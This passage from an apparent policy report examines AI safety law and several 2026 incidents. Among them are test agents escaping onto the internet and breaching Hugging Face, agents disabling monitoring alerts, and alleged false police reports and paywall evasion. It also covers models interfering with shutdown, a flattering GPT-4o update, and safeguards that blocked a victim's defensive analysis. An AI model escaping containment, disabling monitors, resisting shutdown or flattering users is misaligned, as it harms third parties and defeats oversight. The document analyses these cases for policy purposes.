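Frontier developers have less room than employers to exempt themselves, because SB 53 covers companies by computing power and revenue. But developers regain much of that discretion under their frameworks, where they decide whether their own models have reached a threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, much as an employer might judge that its recruiters make the final decision. In both cases, the judgement meant that a burdensome duty did not apply.

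### What companies did without a legal duty

Some major safety decisions of 2026 had no visible connection to a plan requirement. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The hack of Hugging Face the month before led to this change, although the incident was too small to fall under SB 53's reporting rule.

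In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and no law required it.

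The delay may have cost Anthropic a good deal and achieved little. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A few weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. But the delay was meant to gain time for security and alignment work, and its value depends on how the company uses that time.

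| What companies did | Did a law require it? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve published frameworks by December 2025 | No American law did yet | Voluntary pledges and the example of rivals |
| Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance frameworks | SB 53 requires a framework, but not a separate one | SB 53 |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own | No | Competition; perhaps also the wish to avoid binding promises |
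| Anthropic let METR staff into its offices | No | Amodei's pledge |
| OpenAI slowed development in August 2026 | No | The hack of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026 | No | The company's own judgement, possibly with an eye to future laws |

The last column is partly guesswork, because companies rarely explain all their motives. Firms can also respond to laws that haven't been passed. Bui suggested that some American factories cut pollution to head off stricter regulation, and a developer might likewise slow down because legislators are considering a licence or a shutdown power. In that case, a decision that looks voluntary would be partly a response to the threat of a prescriptive rule. But Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, in September 2023, and a company like that might have delayed its model even without such a threat.

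### Data that would show an effect

Researchers can grade companies' frameworks to see whether a law improves the documents. To learn whether it changes conduct, they would need to know what companies do when a plan becomes inconvenient. The most useful record would list every time a test result required a company to act on a promise, what the company did, and how long it took. If a framework has never delayed a release or forced an extra safeguard, the company's models may be safe, but the thresholds may also be so high that no model is likely to reach them.

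The division into binding and voluntary documents offers a comparison that does not need an unregulated company. Auditors could take the promises a company had made before SB 53, sort them by whether they later became binding, and check how many the company kept before and after the law. In an invented example, the company keeps 70% of the first group before the law and 85% after it. For the promises that stayed voluntary, the figures are 72% and 77%. The estimated effect is

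(85 − 70) − (77 − 72) = 10 percentage points

With 40 promises in each group, chance would move that figure by about 13 points either way, so data from one company would not be enough to settle the question. With twelve companies and 480 promises in each group, chance would move it by about 4 points, and a 10-point effect would be detectable. The calculation understates the effect of chance because it treats each promise as independent, when a well-run company tends to keep most of its promises. The comparison would also mislead if companies made binding only the promises they were already getting better at keeping. Auditors could reduce that problem by comparing promises of similar difficulty.

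Outsiders can't observe how AI companies use their own models internally, so they need separate data on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers disclose what their models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Companies could put the sensitive parts in the confidential summaries they must already submit to California. If the state asked every developer the same questions each quarter, it could see whether monitoring covered a growing or shrinking share of the work that AI agents do. It would also need to verify a sample of the answers, because a company can miss a gap in a safeguard for eleven months.

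## AI incidents and what a shutdown requirement would have changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the breach, and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite it as a reason for their bill. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, but did not realise in time that it needed to.

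### How the July breach unfolded

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial model. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that the company never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The agents searched for the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face because they guessed that the answers might be there.

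| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd activity. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and block the weaknesses they know about |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
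| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents attacking its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had found later |

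Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with the detection. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without any control over the model behind the attack. It did not know which model that was or whether anyone could switch it off.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. California said in a later lawsuit that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, but the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's network, and staff recognised the link to Hugging Face only the next day. Most of the timeline comes from OpenAI, which has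 an interest in looking competent. However, much of it is embarrassing to the company, and Hugging Face reported what happened on its own systems before it knew who was responsible.

### How much a faster stop would have saved

The alert on 19 July came eleven days after the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped the tests a day later. A perfect stop mechanism could therefore have ended the tests only about one day sooner. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days before the alert. Citigroup's staff also took longer to notice their error than to cancel the order.

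Speed would have mattered if OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the agents. If they were spread evenly over the two and a half days that California says the attack lasted, the agents took about 280 actions an hour:

17,000 ÷ 60 hours = 283

An hour's delay in finding a manager to approve the shutdown would then have been costly.

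OpenAI had two earlier chances to prevent the breach. On 27 June, staff saw the warning and decided not to stop the run. On 5 July they took the affected service offline, but the tests were running again on 7 July and agents were on the internet on 8 July. The company had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another.

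Staff at the Salem nuclear plant likewise restarted their reactor without understanding what had gone wrong. A later rule required plants to find the cause of every unplanned shutdown before restarting. A similar rule for AI tests might have prevented the July breach, whereas a requirement that staff be able to stop the model would not have. OpenAI's account does not include the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so the decision on 27 June may have been reasonable given what the staff on duty knew at the time.

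OpenAI also ran this test without the monitoring and other safeguards it uses in its products, which it believes would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A developer measuring how well a model hacks has a good reason to turn off safeguards that make it refuse, but much less reason to turn off a monitor that only raises an alarm. A good risk plan would treat refusal safeguards and monitoring separately.

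However, OpenAI was already subject to a plan requirement. California's SB 53, which had been in force for six months, requires a framework that addresses both internal use and the response to safety incidents. The breach is therefore evidence against plan requirements as California currently enforces them, with no inspectors and with a definition of reportable incidents too narrow to include this one. It is weaker evidence against a plan requirement that has an outsider check whether monitoring covers the tests.

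A shutdown requirement might have helped with the clean-up. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July but did not completely stop the research model until 25 July, or shut down the last related version until 29 July. A developer that had to show in a drill that it could stop a model completely would need an up-to-date list of every copy it was running. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since the dangerous tests had already ended.

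Even a complete stop would not have removed the 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, which responders had to remove themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how a different internal model used what earlier agents had left behind. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so legally requiring a stop mechanism does not guarantee that it will work.

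### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

The sponsors did not write their bill in response to the breach. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced in Congress* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill on 23 July, but the earlier drafting date may explain why the text fits the event so badly.

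The main difficulty is that the House of Representatives bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The event most often used to justify the bill happened while OpenAI was running a standard test with set tasks, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense, so on this reading the bill excludes it.

The research model may fall outside the bill for a second reason. The bill's conditions about customers and revenue refer to "such technology". If "technology" means OpenAI's AI systems in general, the company clearly meets them. If it means one particular model, the research model does not meet them, because it had no customers or revenue. GPT-5.6 would not meet them either, because it was new in 2026 and the revenue that would count is from 2025. This reading would exempt every new model until at least the following year. The sponsors are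 very unlikely to have intended that, but a company's lawyers could argue for it.

The bill defines loss of control as pursuing an unintended goal, so OpenAI could also argue that only its agents' methods were unintended. It had intended them to solve the test, and they were still trying to solve it when they broke into Hugging Face. This argument is weaker, because the definition's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission, whatever the system's final goal.

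The bill arguably covers the breach, because red-teaming under the bill needs a controlled environment. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. A court might also consider the purpose of the exclusion. It is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely without reporting each instance, and that reason no longer applies once the behaviour harms somebody else. This seems the better reading of the bill's purpose, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing an emergency order would have a strong reason to contest that reading.

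Suppose that the bill had been in force and did apply. Its 15-day limit for reports would have given these deadlines:

| If OpenAI had to report | Latest date for the report | State of the breach by then |
|---|---|---|
| The warning of 27 June | 12 July | In progress |
| The compromise found on 5 July | 20 July | Over for a week |
| The breach, once recognised on 20 July | 4 August | Already public for two weeks |

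The Secretary of Homeland Security could have ordered a stop only after finding out whose the agents were. Nobody outside OpenAI knew that before 20 July, when the company stopped the tests without an order. The power to order a stop would have been more useful if OpenAI had kept the tests running.

Congress could close the gap by excluding only events that stay inside the controlled environment and by covering every model a large developer runs, including those it doesn't sell. The vetoed SB 1047 was better on the second point because its shutdown duty also covered models still in training.

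### Incidents that came to light later

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers, lists several other cases that emerged in the autumn. It alleges that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and gained access to an Australian government health database. It also alleges that Anthropic's models gave the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder and, in a separate incident, got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The groups rely largely on press reports and want a court to restrain the companies, so the complaint is not a neutral record.

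The agents in the Hugging Face breach needed days and thousands of actions, which gave somebody time to intervene. A model can send police a false report in one step, and stopping the model afterwards does not withdraw the report, though it could prevent a second one. To prevent the first, a developer has to decide beforehand what an agent may do without a person's approval, and that decision belongs in a risk plan.

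The AI Kill Switch Act would fit another case better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The bill lists subverting a monitor as an example of loss of control and doesn't require that anyone be hurt, and agents doing a company's ordinary work are not in a structured test. It remains unclear whether the bill covers a model used only inside the company. The case also shows a weakness in relying on a person to trigger the shutdown, because an agent that turns off the alerts may keep that person from learning of the problem.

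### California sues OpenAI

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, four months after the breach.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its title page. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a danger to the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI made misleading promises about safety and endangered the public by testing, without proper safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous.

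Neither law requires a developer to write a risk plan or build a stop mechanism. Both cover the company's conduct and its effects in general terms, much like the general duty to keep a workplace safe. The title page does not cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a business practice that breaks another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

The older laws offer remedies beyond SB 53's fines. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A court order could also require OpenAI, for example, to monitor every test or keep a tested stop mechanism, which would in effect be a prescriptive rule for one company. But lawsuits are slow, and the judge would have to decide technical questions that a specialist regulator might handle better.

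Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. This is his most relevant allegation for plan requirements because, if he proves it, the company had a plan and failed to carry it out. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

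### A government order that cut off two models

In June 2026, the US government issued an order that cut off access to two deployed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a weakness that alarmed officials. The order "took effect at once", according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic complied that evening using only its ordinary control of a hosted service.

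The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that it most likely rested on a 2018 export control statute. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. This order was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

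The officials were concerned about hacking, and it isn't obvious how a weakness in that area relates to weapons of mass destruction. Without the text of the order, outsiders can't judge whether the statute supported it.

The order hurt users, who lost access to Fable 5 without notice, although they could still use Anthropic's older models. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it might have kept some of the engineers best placed to fix the weakness away from the model. The government lifted the controls after 18 days.

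Nobody has shown that the order prevented any harm. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an interest in playing down the weakness, but officials gave it only verbal evidence and published none.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's analysis warns that the Commerce Department may have to keep relying on private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. That reliance is a better argument for the AI Kill Switch Act than the July breach. Officials have already shown they can get a hosted model switched off within hours, so the bill's main contribution would be to specify who decides, on what grounds, and how a company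 can appeal.

Restricting which customers can use a model also does not limit its use inside the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Within two weeks, agents running on GPT-5.6 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's test environment.

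Limits on what a model will do can also hamper defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A government that ordered developers to disable hacking-related abilities during an emergency could cause the same problem for every victim at once, unless the order exempted them.

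### A chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers also withdraw models without an order. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. PPC Land reports that a Florida lawsuit later quoted OpenAI's admission that the model's responses had become skewed this way.

Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff had concluded that the update was a mistake. That night they changed the instructions the model received with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause new faults. Users did not lose the service because the company had a working version to go back to.

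Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and trials with users looked good, and the company had not tested specifically for flattery. It later said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch. A shutdown requirement would have changed little, though it might have made the company practise returning to the old version faster. A plan that gave testers' doubts more weight might have prevented the release.

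| Event | Who noticed the problem? | Time to stop | Who could stop it? | What was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days after agents reached the internet | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own systems | Monitoring of the tests, and a rule for restarting them |
| Export order, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | About four and a half hours after the order | Anthropic | A way to identify foreign users, and a public legal process |
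| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI's staff | About four days after release | OpenAI | A test for flattery before release |

In all three cases, the developer could stop the model and did so after deciding to or being told to. But these well-known events at two large companies may not be typical. The more than 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted would be much more informative if the company disclosed how long each one lasted, who noticed it and how it ended. Those details would show whether staff noticed nearly all of them within minutes, which would make the July breach a rare lapse, or whether many went on for days, which would mean OpenAI was lucky that only a few did serious damage.
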